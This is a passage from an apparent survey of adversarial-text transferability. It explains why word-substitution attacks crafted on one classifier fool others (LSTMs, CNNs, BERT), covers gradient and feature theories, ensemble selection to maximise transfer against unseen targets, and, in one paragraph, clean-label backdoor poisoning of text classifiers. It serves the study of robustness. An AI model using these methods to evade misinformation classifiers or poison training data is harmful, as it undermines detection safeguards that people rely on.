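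The number of texts that transfer also depends on how often PWWS fools the source model. With a 30% budget on AG News, it succeeded 64.1% of the time against LSTMs and 33.2% of the time against BERT. If the transfer rates above held under the same budget, an attacker who started with 1,000 texts would end up with about 226 that fool a CNN when working from an LSTM, and about 116 when working from BERT. BERT yields roughly half as many because PWWS fools it about half as often, while the texts that do fool it transfer about as well as the LSTM's.

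### What protects the BERT family

The BERT models differ from the other models in the grid in tokenization, architecture and pre-training. The grid contains no Transformer trained from scratch and no LSTM that reads sub-words, so the study doesn't show which of these differences protects the BERT models. Yuan and colleagues suggest pre-training and tokenization, which is plausible, but none of their comparisons rules out architecture.

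Direct attacks provide some evidence on whether sub-word tokenization makes a classifier harder to fool. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduces BODEGA, a framework for attacking classifiers that detect misinformation. The study tests BERT and a BiLSTM that uses BERT's sub-word tokenizer but has no pre-training. It scores attacks from 0 to 1, multiplying success by two measures of how similar the altered text is to the original. When the attacker's aim was to pass non-credible text off as credible, the best attack scored between 0.59 and 0.66 on the BiLSTM across four tasks, and between 0.39 and 0.57 on BERT. The BiLSTM was the easier target on every task. Sub-word tokenization alone therefore does not seem to protect a model from direct attack as well as BERT is protected, though it might still help against texts crafted against a word-based model.

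Pre-trained vectors, together with character input, may provide part of BERT's protection without a change of architecture. The ELMo models have both, but use the same LSTM, BiLSTM and CNN architectures as the rest of the grid. Texts from word-based models fooled them about 32% of the time, compared with 39% to 49% for word-based targets and about 17% for the BERT family. A Transformer trained only on AG News, or a BiLSTM pre-trained on as much text as BERT, would better separate the effects of pre-training and architecture.

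It isn't clear that more pre-training gives more protection. Yuan and colleagues report that within the BERT family, models pre-trained on more data were better at resisting texts made on models pre-trained on less. But texts made outside the family, on the word2vec CNN described earlier, fooled RoBERTa 15% of the time and BERT 12%, even though RoBERTa had far more pre-training data. Texts made on a range of other word-based LSTMs, BiLSTMs and CNNs also fooled BERT least often and ALBERT most often.

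For many attackers, the most relevant transfer rate may be the one between models of the same family. The BODEGA researchers argue that once a design becomes popular, developers use it for most related problems, so an attacker can often guess roughly what the target is. If source and target are both fine-tuned BERT-like models, the relevant rate is 39.6%, not the 17% to 19% from older networks.

### Later tests of transfer

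*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) still relies on Yuan and colleagues for how model design affects the transfer of adversarial texts. The follow-up work it lists addresses other questions, such as whether an attacker can compromise a BERT-based online service, or whether adversarial texts transfer between topic models (statistical models of the themes in a collection of texts).

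Most of the later experiments use transfer to rank attacks rather than to compare models. *BeamAttack* (2023) makes adversarial texts on BERT with the MR dataset and tests them on a CNN and an LSTM. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) and *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) test texts made on BERT against a CNN, and the reverse. In each case the new attack transfers better than its rivals. Because BERT and a CNN differ in nearly everything, transfer between them cannot show which difference matters. None of these experiments changes one feature of a model at a time, so the ranking of tokenization, architecture, embedding and depth still comes only from Yuan and colleagues.

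Transfer rates also vary widely between studies. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* claims a success rate of more than 80% for its best method when texts are transferred between BERT and a CNN. In the 63-model study, the rates with the PWWS attack were 16.9% from CNNs to the BERT family and 34.8% in the other direction. The two studies compare similar pairs of models, so most of the gap probably comes from the attack, the words it may use, the datasets or how success is counted.

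How the task affects transfer is also unsettled. Jin and colleagues found more transfer for inference than for ordinary classification. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) finds the reverse, with more transfer on Yelp reviews than on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset like SNLI, yet presents this as agreeing with Jin and colleagues.

*TextGrad* (2022) looks at transfer within the BERT family, testing its gradient-based attack on classifiers built from BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. These three models share the features that distinguish the family from other models, so comparing them can't show how those features affect transfer. The attack also takes its candidate words from the pre-trained version of the model it is attacking, so changing the source model changes the candidate words too. A difference in transfer might come from either change.

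A study of backdoor attacks gives some indirect support for the gap between Transformers and older networks. In these attacks, the attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that a trigger phrase later controls the classifier's answer. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) uses a source model to choose which training examples to alter. Choices made with BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT worked well when any of the three was the target. Choices made with an LSTM generally worked less well on these Transformers, especially on IMDB. This resembles the low transfer of adversarial texts from LSTMs to the BERT family, but it is only an analogy, because the source model here selects training examples instead of making texts that fool a trained classifier.

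The 2024 InCrediblAE competition measured direct attacks rather than transfer, because the teams could query the target model that was initially kept secret. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how six teams tried to fool misinformation classifiers on five tasks. The teams knew about two of the targets, a BiLSTM and BERT, from the start. The organizers revealed the third, a RoBERTa model they had trained to resist attack, one week before the deadline, and the teams could then query it as often as they liked. On the rumor detection task, one team sent it an average of 15,458 queries per text.

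The organizers ran the existing attack BERT-Attack against all three models, which allows a comparison of them as targets. It changed the BiLSTM's label more often than BERT's on every task, by margins ranging from 2 points on biased news to 35 points on rumors. How RoBERTa compared with BERT depended on the task. On propaganda detection, the attack changed the label of 80% of texts for the BiLSTM, 70% for BERT and 32% for RoBERTa, but on fact-checking the figures were 86%, 77% and 79%. The organizers had also trained RoBERTa on texts made with BERT-Attack, so its low figures may reflect preparation for that one attack. The winning team, OpenFact, changed RoBERTa's label on 71% to 100% of texts, depending on the task, although human judges found the meaning intact in only 11% of the fact-checking texts they examined. A strict test of transfer would have given RoBERTa the same texts that each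 team made to fool the BiLSTM and BERT.

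## Why the same replacement fools different models

LSTMs, CNNs and the BERT family are very different networks, yet texts that Yuan and colleagues made to fool one kind also fooled the others between 17% and 36% of the time. All the models had learned from the same news stories, so the shared data are an obvious possible cause. Most attempts to test that idea, and to work out the mathematics of transfer, use images, where an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount. A few also use Android malware, which researchers describe with long lists of yes-or-no features. That is a little closer to text, since a word is also either present or absent.

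### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks in a photo, scaled so that its average is zero. For two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful when the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, and robustly useful when that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It helps predict the label, but a small change to the input can make it indicate the wrong one.

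Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalize it for using such features, and two classifiers trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same ones. A change to the text that reverses one of these shared features should mislead both.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. The researchers used a fixed rule to assign each class a different target class. They altered every training image slightly until a standard network, a ResNet-50, put it in the target class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged and every label looked wrong. New networks trained on these images still classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong classes, so the networks must have learned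 from the tiny alterations. When the researchers instead chose each image's target class at random, the visible content was uninformative rather than misleading, and accuracy rose to 63.3%.

If transfer comes from shared features, images made on the ResNet-50 should more easily fool architectures that learn these features easily. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The better an architecture then did on ordinary test images, the more often adversarial images from the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. Five architectures is a small sample, and some may simply resemble a ResNet-50 in several ways at once.

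In a study that Ilyas and colleagues cite, Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial images designed not to transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify well from them. This supports the link between transfer and features that generalize, because it suggests that some adversarial examples do not depend on such features and that those are the ones that do not transfer.

All this evidence comes from images, but the idea also applies to words. Suppose people tend to write "film" when they like what they watched and "movie" when they don't. The word choice then helps predict the label, and swapping one word for the other reverses the signal without changing the meaning. Whether a feature is fragile depends on which changes the attacker may make, so in a word-replacement attack it depends on which replacements the substitution sets allow.

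### Overlapping regions of error

Shared features should make different models err in the same places. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured this overlap by counting the independent directions in which a small change to an input causes an error. A second model is more likely to share at least one of these directions if the first has dozens than if it has only one.

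The number of directions that cause an error depends on how large an effect the error requires. In a small region where the model behaves almost linearly, one direction has the largest effect. At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have at least a fraction α of that effect. If an error requires half of the largest effect, at most four such directions will work, but if a fifth is enough, up to 25 will.

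For two fully connected networks trained on the MNIST digits, the researchers found an average of 44.28 directions in which changing an image fooled the source model, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, where an average of only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred, but random combinations still fooled the source 80% of the time and the target 63%.

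Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. In the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the original image, and the target network's boundary was 0.32 units from the source's. An alteration that goes slightly past the first boundary will therefore often cross the second too. This supports the idea that word-replacement attacks transfer less well because they stop at the first error, although replacing words can't alter a text in such small steps. The boundaries were much further apart when the source was a support vector machine, perhaps because of how the researchers had built it to handle ten digits.

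An attacker may not need a source model. To fool models that tell 3s from 7s, Tramèr and colleagues computed the average image of each digit and shifted every test image a fixed distance in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. The digits remained easy to read, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The same method worked on Android malware, where changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features reduced accuracy to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. Because the changes were computed from the data alone, the errors are hard to attribute to quirks of any one model.

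But adversarial images don't always transfer, even between two accurate models that are both easy to fool. The linear and quadratic models normally shared more than 60% of their adversarial images. The researchers then added an artificial clue by giving two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel helps on its own, so the linear model, which can only add up pixel values, could not use the clue. The quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly.

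Both models were still easy to fool, but by different changes. Ordinary adversarial alterations fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither change transferred to the other model, so the researchers had to combine them to fool both.

The clue is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has the same property. Still, text classifiers that tokenize differently may be a milder case of it. A character-based model can learn from parts of words that are missing from a word-based model's input, such as an ending or a capital letter, and few adversarial texts fool both kinds of model.

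### Gradients

The overlap between two models' errors has a simple mathematical form when the change to the input is small. A classifier's loss rises as it gives the true label a lower probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a vector, with one entry per input feature, that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Its length, or norm, measures how fast the loss rises in that direction.

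Let **g**ₛ be the source model's gradient and **g**ₜ the target model's. The attacker may change the input by a step **δ** of length at most ε.

1. A small step raises the source's loss by about **δ** · **g**ₛ, the sum of the products of matching entries.
2. This sum is largest when the step points in the same direction as the gradient and has the full length, so the attacker chooses **δ** = ε **g**ₛ / ‖**g**ₛ‖.
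3. The same step raises the target's loss by about **δ** · **g**ₜ = ε (**g**ₛ · **g**ₜ) / ‖**g**ₛ‖.
4. Since **g**ₛ · **g**ₜ = ‖**g**ₛ‖ ‖**g**ₜ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients, the rise in the target's loss is about ε ‖**g**ₜ‖ cos θ.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derive this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* An attacker with full access to the target could raise the target's loss by ε ‖**g**ₜ‖, so the cosine is the fraction of that increase that a transferred attack achieves. If the gradients point the same way, the transferred attack raises the loss as much as a direct one. If they are at right angles, it has no effect, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes the target more confident of the correct label.

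The cosine between two models' gradients is the same in both directions, but the gradient norm is always the target's. Transfer will therefore be asymmetric if one model has a larger gradient than the other, as Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*. The asymmetry is greater for attacks that stop at the first error, as most word-replacement attacks do. In an invented example, a fragile model has a gradient of norm 4, a robust model has one of norm 2, and the cosine is 0.6. Each model makes an error once its loss has risen by 1.

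| Attack | Fragile source, robust target | Robust source, fragile target |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has length 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 4 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| The attack stops at the source's first error | 0.25 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 4 × 0.6 = 1.2 |

The attack transfers only from the robust model to the fragile one. When every step has the same length, the effects differ by a factor of two. When the attack stops early, they differ by a factor of four, because a quarter of a unit is enough to fool the fragile model, and the resulting change is too small to fool the robust one.

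This could explain much of why texts transfer better from BERT models to LSTMs than the other way. If a typical replacement moves BERT's logits less, an attack on BERT has to make bigger changes before it succeeds, and those changes are more than enough to fool many LSTMs. It might also explain why part of the gap remained after allowing for BERT's general robustness. But Yuan and colleagues did not measure gradients or report how many words the attack changed on each model, so this is only a plausible explanation.

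### How well gradients predict transfer

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on telling 8s from 9s in MNIST. They trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times. The models included support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and neural networks. A transferred attack tended to do a larger share of a direct attack's damage when the cosine between the two models' gradients was closer to 1, and this correlation was statistically significant. The cosine is quick to compute and requires no attack, but it requires access to both models, so it is more useful to a researcher than to an attacker who can't see the target.

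They also trained a simpler and a more complex version of each kind of model by varying the regularization, which penalizes large parameter values. The simpler targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool, while the simpler sources produced images that transferred better, even when the sources had only a fifth of the training images.

Simpler models make better sources because their loss is smoother, so an attack is more likely to find a direction that also works on other models. A complex model's loss has many small peaks and dips, whose positions depend on the particular images in its training set. An attack climbs the nearest peak, which the target may not have. Demontis and colleagues checked this by training each source on ten different samples of data. The more a source's loss varied from sample to sample, the less well its adversarial images transferred.

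The main findings also held for Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to a program, up to 30 of 5,000. When the number of changes is limited, the best attack alters the few features with the largest entries in the source model's gradient. Whether it transfers depends on how those features affect the target model's output, even though the other features may affect the two models differently. Word replacement is similar, since a 40-word story may need only one or two changes.

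None of this shows that a simple text classifier makes a better source than a complex one. Demontis and colleagues warn that complexity is comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, so their results can't rank an LSTM against BERT. Yuan and colleagues varied depth, which affected transfer least, but they did not vary regularization, and a deeper network is not necessarily less regularized.

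The correlation between cosines and transfer could have some other cause, such as a general similarity between the models. Adam and colleagues therefore changed the angle deliberately, by training pairs of image classifiers together with an extra loss term that pushed their gradients apart. They report that transfer between the two models fell significantly, which is stronger evidence that the angle itself matters. They also note that putting the gradients at right angles is not a full defense, because an attacker who has both models can fool both by taking a somewhat longer step between the two gradients. Attacks on ensembles rely on the same possibility.

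### Two small text classifiers

A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order, gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, so the effect of each word is easy to see. In this invented example, two such classifiers, A and B, have learned from different samples of film reviews. Each labels a review positive if its total is above zero.

| Word | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|
| touching | +0.6 | +0.5 |
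| affecting | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| film | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| movie | −0.7 | −0.6 |

Both models give "A touching film" a score of 0.9 (the word "a" has a weight of zero). A swap changes the score by the new word's weight minus the old word's weight:

- Replacing "film" with "movie" lowers both scores by 1.0, to −0.1. Both models now label the review negative.
- Replacing "touching" with "affecting" lowers A's score by 1.1, to −0.2, but B's score by only 0.1, to 0.8. Only A changes its label.

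"Film" and "movie" occur in thousands of reviews, so both models have learned the same pattern from the data. "Affecting" is rare and happened to appear in a few negative reviews in A's training data, so what A learned about it is noise. Swapping in "affecting" lowers A's score slightly more than the swap between "film" and "movie" does. An attack that uses only A's scores will therefore choose "affecting", and the result will not transfer.

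More generally, each weight is the sum of a part that reflects the data and a part that is peculiar to the model. If *d* is the first part and *n* the second, replacing word *w* with word *v* changes A's score by

[*d*(*v*) − *d*(*w*)] + [*n*ₐ(*v*) − *n*ₐ(*w*)].

The change in B's score has the same first bracket but a different second one. The swap is likely to transfer when the first bracket is large. Rare words make the second bracket larger because a model has few examples from which to estimate their weights. An attack that searches for the most damaging word will often choose one with a poorly estimated weight.

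The gradient argument also applies here, and its approximation becomes exact. In a bag-of-words model, the gradient of the score with respect to the word counts is the list of weights, and a swap lowers one count by one and raises another by one. Unlike with images, the attacker can make only the changes that the substitution sets allow, so two models whose weights disagree on most words can still fail on the same swap.

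The example also shows a limit of the text experiments. If A and B had learned from the same reviews, both would have seen "affecting" in the same few negative ones and might have learned the same misleading weight. The swap would then transfer even though it reflects an accident of the sample rather than a general habit of film reviewers. Yuan and colleagues trained all their classifiers on the same data, so their transfer rates include transfers caused by such accidents. Szegedy and colleagues trained digit classifiers on separate halves of the data, and the networks still shared weaknesses, which suggests that shared accidents are not the whole cause. Training text classifiers on separate halves of AG News would show how much these accidents contribute.

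In a neural network, unlike in a bag-of-words model, a word's effect depends on the words around it. The same replacement can therefore fool two networks in one sentence but only one of them in another.

### Changes to the input and changes inside the model

Two networks can produce the same outputs while storing information in quite different ways. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why attacks on the input transfer between models but attacks on a model's internal numbers usually do not.

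Their proof starts with a model that turns an input *x* into a list of *H* numbers, φ(*x*), called its representation. The model's output is *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*), where *w* is a list of weights. A second model uses the representation *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. Its output is (*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)), which equals *w* · φ(*x*) because *Q* and *Q*⁻¹ cancel. The two models therefore give the same output for every input.

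The two models give the same output for every input, including an attacker's altered input *x* + **δ**, so the attack harms both equally.

Now suppose the attacker adds **δ** directly to the representation. The first model's output changes by *w* · **δ** and the second's by *w* · (*Q***δ**). These changes may be equal for a particular **δ**, but they are equal for every **δ** only if *Q*ᵀ*w* = *w*, which is not true of most matrices *Q*.

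For example, suppose one model stores two quantities as (*a*, *b*) and outputs the first number, while a second model stores them as (*b*, *a*) and outputs the second number. Both models output *a*, but an attacker who lowers the first stored number in each model changes only the first model's output.

Gupta and colleagues also analyze the case where *Q* is a random rotation or reflection. For the change of a given length that most harms the first model, the harm to the second model divided by the harm to the first equals the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*. This ratio has mean zero and variance 1/*H*, so the change is as likely to help the second model as to hurt it. The ratio's typical size is about √(2/(π*H*)), or about 3% for a representation of 768 numbers, the size used in the smaller of the original BERT models.

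They checked the distinction on images with ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seed. Each classified about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Images altered to fool some of the networks fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. Alterations to the networks' internal layers rarely transferred. Some made at the first layer did, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much there.

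A word-replacement attack changes the text itself, so every classifier receives the same altered input. Differences in how classifiers represent words therefore cannot, on their own, stop the attack from transferring. An attack that shifted a text's word vectors without turning them back into words might not transfer to a classifier that represents words differently.

However, the proof assumes that the two models agree on all inputs, including altered ones, and this agreement is what most needs explaining. Two real text classifiers may agree on nearly all ordinary news stories and still disagree on one altered to say that lawmakers want to "contract" a budget. Shared patterns in the training data can lead them to agree on some altered stories but not all, which fits the modest transfer rates between text classifiers.

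### Word importance in text classifiers

Yuan and colleagues tested which words the 18 one-layer networks from their grid and the three BERT models relied on in one AG News story, which begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings update". They replaced one word at a time with the "unknown" symbol and measured how far the logarithm of the true label's probability fell for each model. Most of the models relied mainly on the same three words: "Storage", "servers" and "HP".

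They then replaced "Storage" with each of eight substitutes. "Depot" did the most damage in nine of the twelve word-based models and in all three models with ELMo vectors. In one of the other word-based models, "store" did slightly more damage than "depot", and in the remaining two no substitute had a measurable effect. One possible reason is the retailer Home Depot, whose results would appear in business stories, but the study does not examine this.

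The models agreed much more on the order of the substitutes than on the size of their effects. Among the nine models in which "depot" did the most damage, the fall ranged from 0.04, which lowers the true label's probability by about 4%, to 6.38, which divides it by almost 600. In the gradient formula, the models' gradients seem to have similar directions but very different norms. An attacker could use almost any of the nine models to find the most damaging word, but the swap would change the predictions of only some of them.

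Five of the other substitutes were "entrepot", "storehouse", "reposition", "warehousing" and "repositing". Within each word-based model, all five had the same effect to two decimal places. Probably none of them was in the models' vocabulary, so the models replaced each one with the "unknown" symbol, and swapping "Storage" for a rare synonym amounted to deleting it.

So a rare word can either limit transfer or help it. If it occurs a few times in the training data, its weight may be mostly noise, and the swap may fool only the source. If it is missing from the vocabulary, the swap removes the original word's evidence from every word-based model. A character-based model can still use its letters, and in two of the three character-based models the five words had different effects. This may partly explain why tokenization matters so much for transfer, and why thesaurus-based attacks, which draw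 on many obscure synonyms, work well between word-based models. "Depot" did more damage than the unknown words in most of these models, so it must have added evidence for a wrong label as well as removing evidence for the right one.

In the BERT models, no substitute lowered the log-likelihood by more than 0.02. Yuan and colleagues conclude that these models spread their attention over more words, so changing one matters less. That may be right, but log-likelihood is a poor measure of a word's effect on a very confident model. If a swap lowers the true label's lead over its only rival by 2 logits, the log-likelihood falls by about 1.23 when the lead starts at 0.5, but by only about 0.002 when it starts at 8. BERT could have reacted to "depot" as strongly as other models did and still shown almost no change in log-likelihood. Maps of the logits would separate the two explanations. Either would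 make BERT hard to fool with a few replacements, but neither explains much about BERT as a source of adversarial texts, since the texts made to fool it transfer about as well as the average.

The maps cover only one sentence, so they illustrate how models come to share a weakness but not how common this is. Yuan and colleagues looked for evidence across a whole dataset by comparing how often the words in their replacement rules occur with each label in the training data.

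### Weaknesses from shared pre-training

Classifiers can also inherit a weakness from a shared pre-trained model. If that model treats two synonyms very differently, classifiers that different developers build from it may do so too, even if nothing in the developers' own training data supports the difference.

The study of 63 models contains a strong hint of this. Its ELMo models include LSTMs, BiLSTMs and CNNs, but all start from vectors computed by the same pre-trained network. Adversarial texts transferred far better within this group than within any other. Sharing a simple list of word vectors made less difference. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which have similar designs but were pre-trained separately, had the second-lowest transfer rate within a group.

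Inherited weaknesses would produce this pattern, though Yuan and colleagues do not interpret it that way. The ELMo models are also the only ones in the study that read both words and characters, which could account for some of the difference. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune several classifiers from one copy of BERT and several more from copies pre-trained separately, all with the same design and labelled data. If weaknesses pass from a pre-trained model to the classifiers fine-tuned from it, adversarial texts should transfer better within the first group than within the second.

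## How ensembles are used to find texts that transfer

An attacker with only one source model can't tell whether a word that misleads the model exploits a pattern other classifiers have also learned or a quirk of that model's training. Using several source models helps distinguish the two, because the models share the patterns but few of the quirks. Researchers therefore attack a group of source models, called an ensemble, as if it were a single model.

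### Averaging the models' scores

The two invented film-review classifiers from the previous section, A and B, show what averaging does. Both give "A touching film" a score of 0.9 and label a review positive if its score is above zero.

| Swap | Fall in A's score | Fall in B's score | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "touching" to "affecting" | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| "film" to "movie" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

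An attack on A alone chooses "affecting", which fools only A. An attack on the average score chooses "movie", which fools both.

In general, a swap's effect on a model is the sum of a part that reflects the data and a part peculiar to that model. Averaging over *m* models preserves the data's part and shrinks the rest. If the peculiar parts have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, their average has variance

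ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*m*.

Adding models reduces only the term (1 − ρ)σ²/*m*. Six models remove five-sixths of it and twelve remove eleven-twelfths, so the later models add little. The term ρσ² stays the same, and to reduce it the attacker needs models that make different mistakes, perhaps because they tokenize text differently or learned from different data.

Yuan and colleagues average the ensemble members' logits for each label and run PWWS or the genetic attack on the result. Image researchers have also averaged probabilities or losses, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. The choice matters when some members are much more confident than others. A word swap can cut the lead of a confident model's predicted label by several logits but barely change the model's probabilities, so averaging probabilities would hide most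 of the progress that averaging logits would show.

Averaging logits has a weakness too, because a few sensitive members can dominate the average. If a swap leaves one member preferring the wrong label by 3 logits and another preferring the right label by 1, the average prefers the wrong label by 1. The attack then stops, although one of the two members still classifies the text correctly. This could easily happen with real text classifiers, since replacing "Storage" with "depot" had hugely different effects on models for which it was the most damaging replacement.

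An ensemble can help even when none of its members resembles the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues altered 1,000 images to fool one convolutional network, and the altered images fooled four Transformer-based classifiers an average of 22.8% of the time. When they attacked four convolutional networks together, the rate rose to 54.4%. Transfer from convolutional networks to Transformers is also poor in text, so ensembles may also help there, although images allow much finer adjustments than word replacement does.

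### A genetic algorithm for choosing the members

Attacking many models together is slow because PWWS must run every classifier in the ensemble for each query. The attacker runs them on private machines, so the target's owner doesn't see these queries. But an ensemble of all 63 models would need about ten times as much computing as an ensemble of six, so Yuan and colleagues looked for small ensembles that would do nearly as well.

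They used a genetic algorithm in which each candidate solution is a set of *m* models, with *m* fixed in advance.

1. Draw a population of random sets from the pool of 63 models.
2. Give each set a fitness score.
3. Pick two sets, favoring those with high scores, merge them, and draw *m* models at random from the merged set to make a new one.
4. Mutate some sets by replacing at most one model with another from the pool.
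5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of generations.

The fitness of a set *S* depends on how well its members' adversarial texts transfer to every model in the pool *T*. Let *r*(*s*, *t*, *a*) be the transfer rate from source *s* to target *t* under attack *a*, and let *A* be the set of attacks. Then

*f*(*S*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ over *t* in *T* of max over *s* in *S*, *s* ≠ *t*, of min over *a* in *A* of *r*(*s*, *t*, *a*).

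This is the average, over all targets, of the highest transfer rate from any member of the set to that target. Each member's rate is its rate under whichever attack transfers worse, and the comparison excludes the target itself if it belongs to the set.

The group averages for AG News under PWWS give a small example if we treat each of four groups (words with random vectors, characters, ELMo and BERT) as a single model. Because there is only one attack, the minimum has no effect. The middle columns of the table show each pair's best rate against each target, as a fraction.

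| Pair | Words | Characters | ELMo | BERT | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo and BERT | 0.406 | 0.328 | 0.408 | 0.216 | 0.340 |
| Characters and BERT | 0.348 | 0.328 | 0.408 | 0.186 | 0.318 |
| Words and BERT | 0.348 | 0.328 | 0.408 | 0.166 | 0.313 |
| Words and ELMo | 0.406 | 0.256 | 0.315 | 0.216 | 0.298 |
| Characters and ELMo | 0.406 | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.295 |
| Words and characters | 0.261 | 0.214 | 0.315 | 0.186 | 0.244 |

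ELMo and BERT make the best pair for an ensemble because adversarial texts made against ELMo transfer better to the word-based model, while those made against BERT transfer better to the character-based one. The word-based and character-based models make the worst pair, even though they tokenize text quite differently. Texts made against either one transfer poorly to the other and to BERT. So differences between members help only if texts made against those members also transfer well.

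### What the fitness score leaves out

The fitness score measures the transfer rate of an attacker who makes separate texts on each member and knows which member's texts will work best on each target. The actual attack makes one text using the members' averaged logits. Its transfer rate could be higher than the fitness score, because averaging filters out the members' quirks, or lower, because a poor member can skew the average. Adding a model to a set never lowers the fitness score, so the score doesn't reflect this harm.

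Yuan and colleagues used single-model rates to save computation. They attacked each of the 63 models once with each algorithm to build a table of rates, and could then score any set of models by looking up numbers in the table. Measuring real transfer rates would have required a new attack on every set in every generation. Scoring from the table takes so little computation that finding the best small ensemble hardly requires a genetic algorithm. A computer could score all 1,953 possible pairs almost instantly, but there are about 68 million possible sets of six.

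The score also depends on the makeup of the pool, because every target counts equally. Of the 63 models, 40 take only words as input, 10 take characters, 10 use ELMo and 3 belong to the BERT family. Adversarial texts transfer so well between ELMo models that adding one of these models to a set of GloVe models would raise the average by nearly five points, judging from the group averages. Adding a first character-based model to a set that already had an ELMo model would raise it by two points at most. This probably explains why every ensemble the algorithm chose for AG News under either attack contains an ELMo model, and why none of those chosen under PWWS contains a purely character-based one.

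The three BERT models together make up less than 5% of the score, so an attacker who expects the target to be a Transformer should weight the pool differently. Yuan and colleagues advise including at least one model for each kind of tokenization, but not models of many different depths. A pool built this way would be smaller and somewhat better balanced than their own.

### The comparison with an expert

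As a baseline, Yuan and colleagues asked a senior researcher to choose ensembles by hand. They asked the researcher to start with the model whose adversarial texts transferred best, then add models that differed from those already chosen in tokenization, architecture or embedding. For the two-model ensemble, the researcher picked a one-layer word-based LSTM with random vectors and a one-layer character-based CNN. Later additions included an ELMo model and BERT.

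For AG News under PWWS, the algorithm selected a four-layer LSTM with ELMo vectors and a six-layer CNN with GloVe vectors as its two-model ensemble. Its six-model ensemble had two ELMo models, three word-based models with different vectors, and RoBERTa. For both datasets and both attacks, all of the algorithm's ensembles of six or seven models include RoBERTa, and none of them include BERT or ALBERT.

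In most cases the algorithm's ensembles transferred better than the expert's, especially when they were small. The worked example suggests that size mattered because the expert started with the same two kinds of model as the worst pair in the table, but had covered all four kinds of input by the fourth model.

The comparison also favors the algorithm because the expert apparently supplied one list of ensembles for all the experiments, while the algorithm produced a separate list for each combination of dataset and attack. In these runs, the minimum over attacks would therefore have covered only one attack. The study reports no comparison with randomly chosen ensembles, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from careful selection and how much from simply attacking several models.

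Both kinds of ensemble clearly beat single source models. Some exceeded the average base transfer rate, the rate between two copies of one model, which Yuan and colleagues treat as the best a single source could achieve. Gains shrank once an ensemble had more than six members. This fits the formula for averaged noise, but other causes would produce the same pattern, such as having few very different models left to add.

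A more serious limitation is that the targets were the remaining models in the pool, and the algorithm had selected the ensemble's members for their measured transfer to those same models. The results therefore show that a few models can cover a known collection, but they are much weaker evidence about a target that nobody had measured. Yuan and colleagues did test three unseen models on SNLI, but they used word-replacement rules drawn from an ensemble, not texts made by attacking the ensemble directly. A stricter test would remove a whole family from the pool, such as every character-based model, choose the ensemble from the rest, and then attack the removed family.

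### Vulnerability and diversity

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, give a theory of how far an ensemble attack falls short of the best possible one. They consider a distribution over the models that training might produce. For an altered input *x*, let *L*ₚ(*x*) be the average loss over that distribution and *L*ₑ(*x*) the average over the *N* source models. The attacker wants *L*ₚ to be high but can only maximize *L*ₑ. The transferability error of *x* is *L*ₚ(*x*\*) − *L*ₚ(*x*), where *x*\* is the allowed alteration with the highest *L*ₚ.

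A short argument bounds this error.

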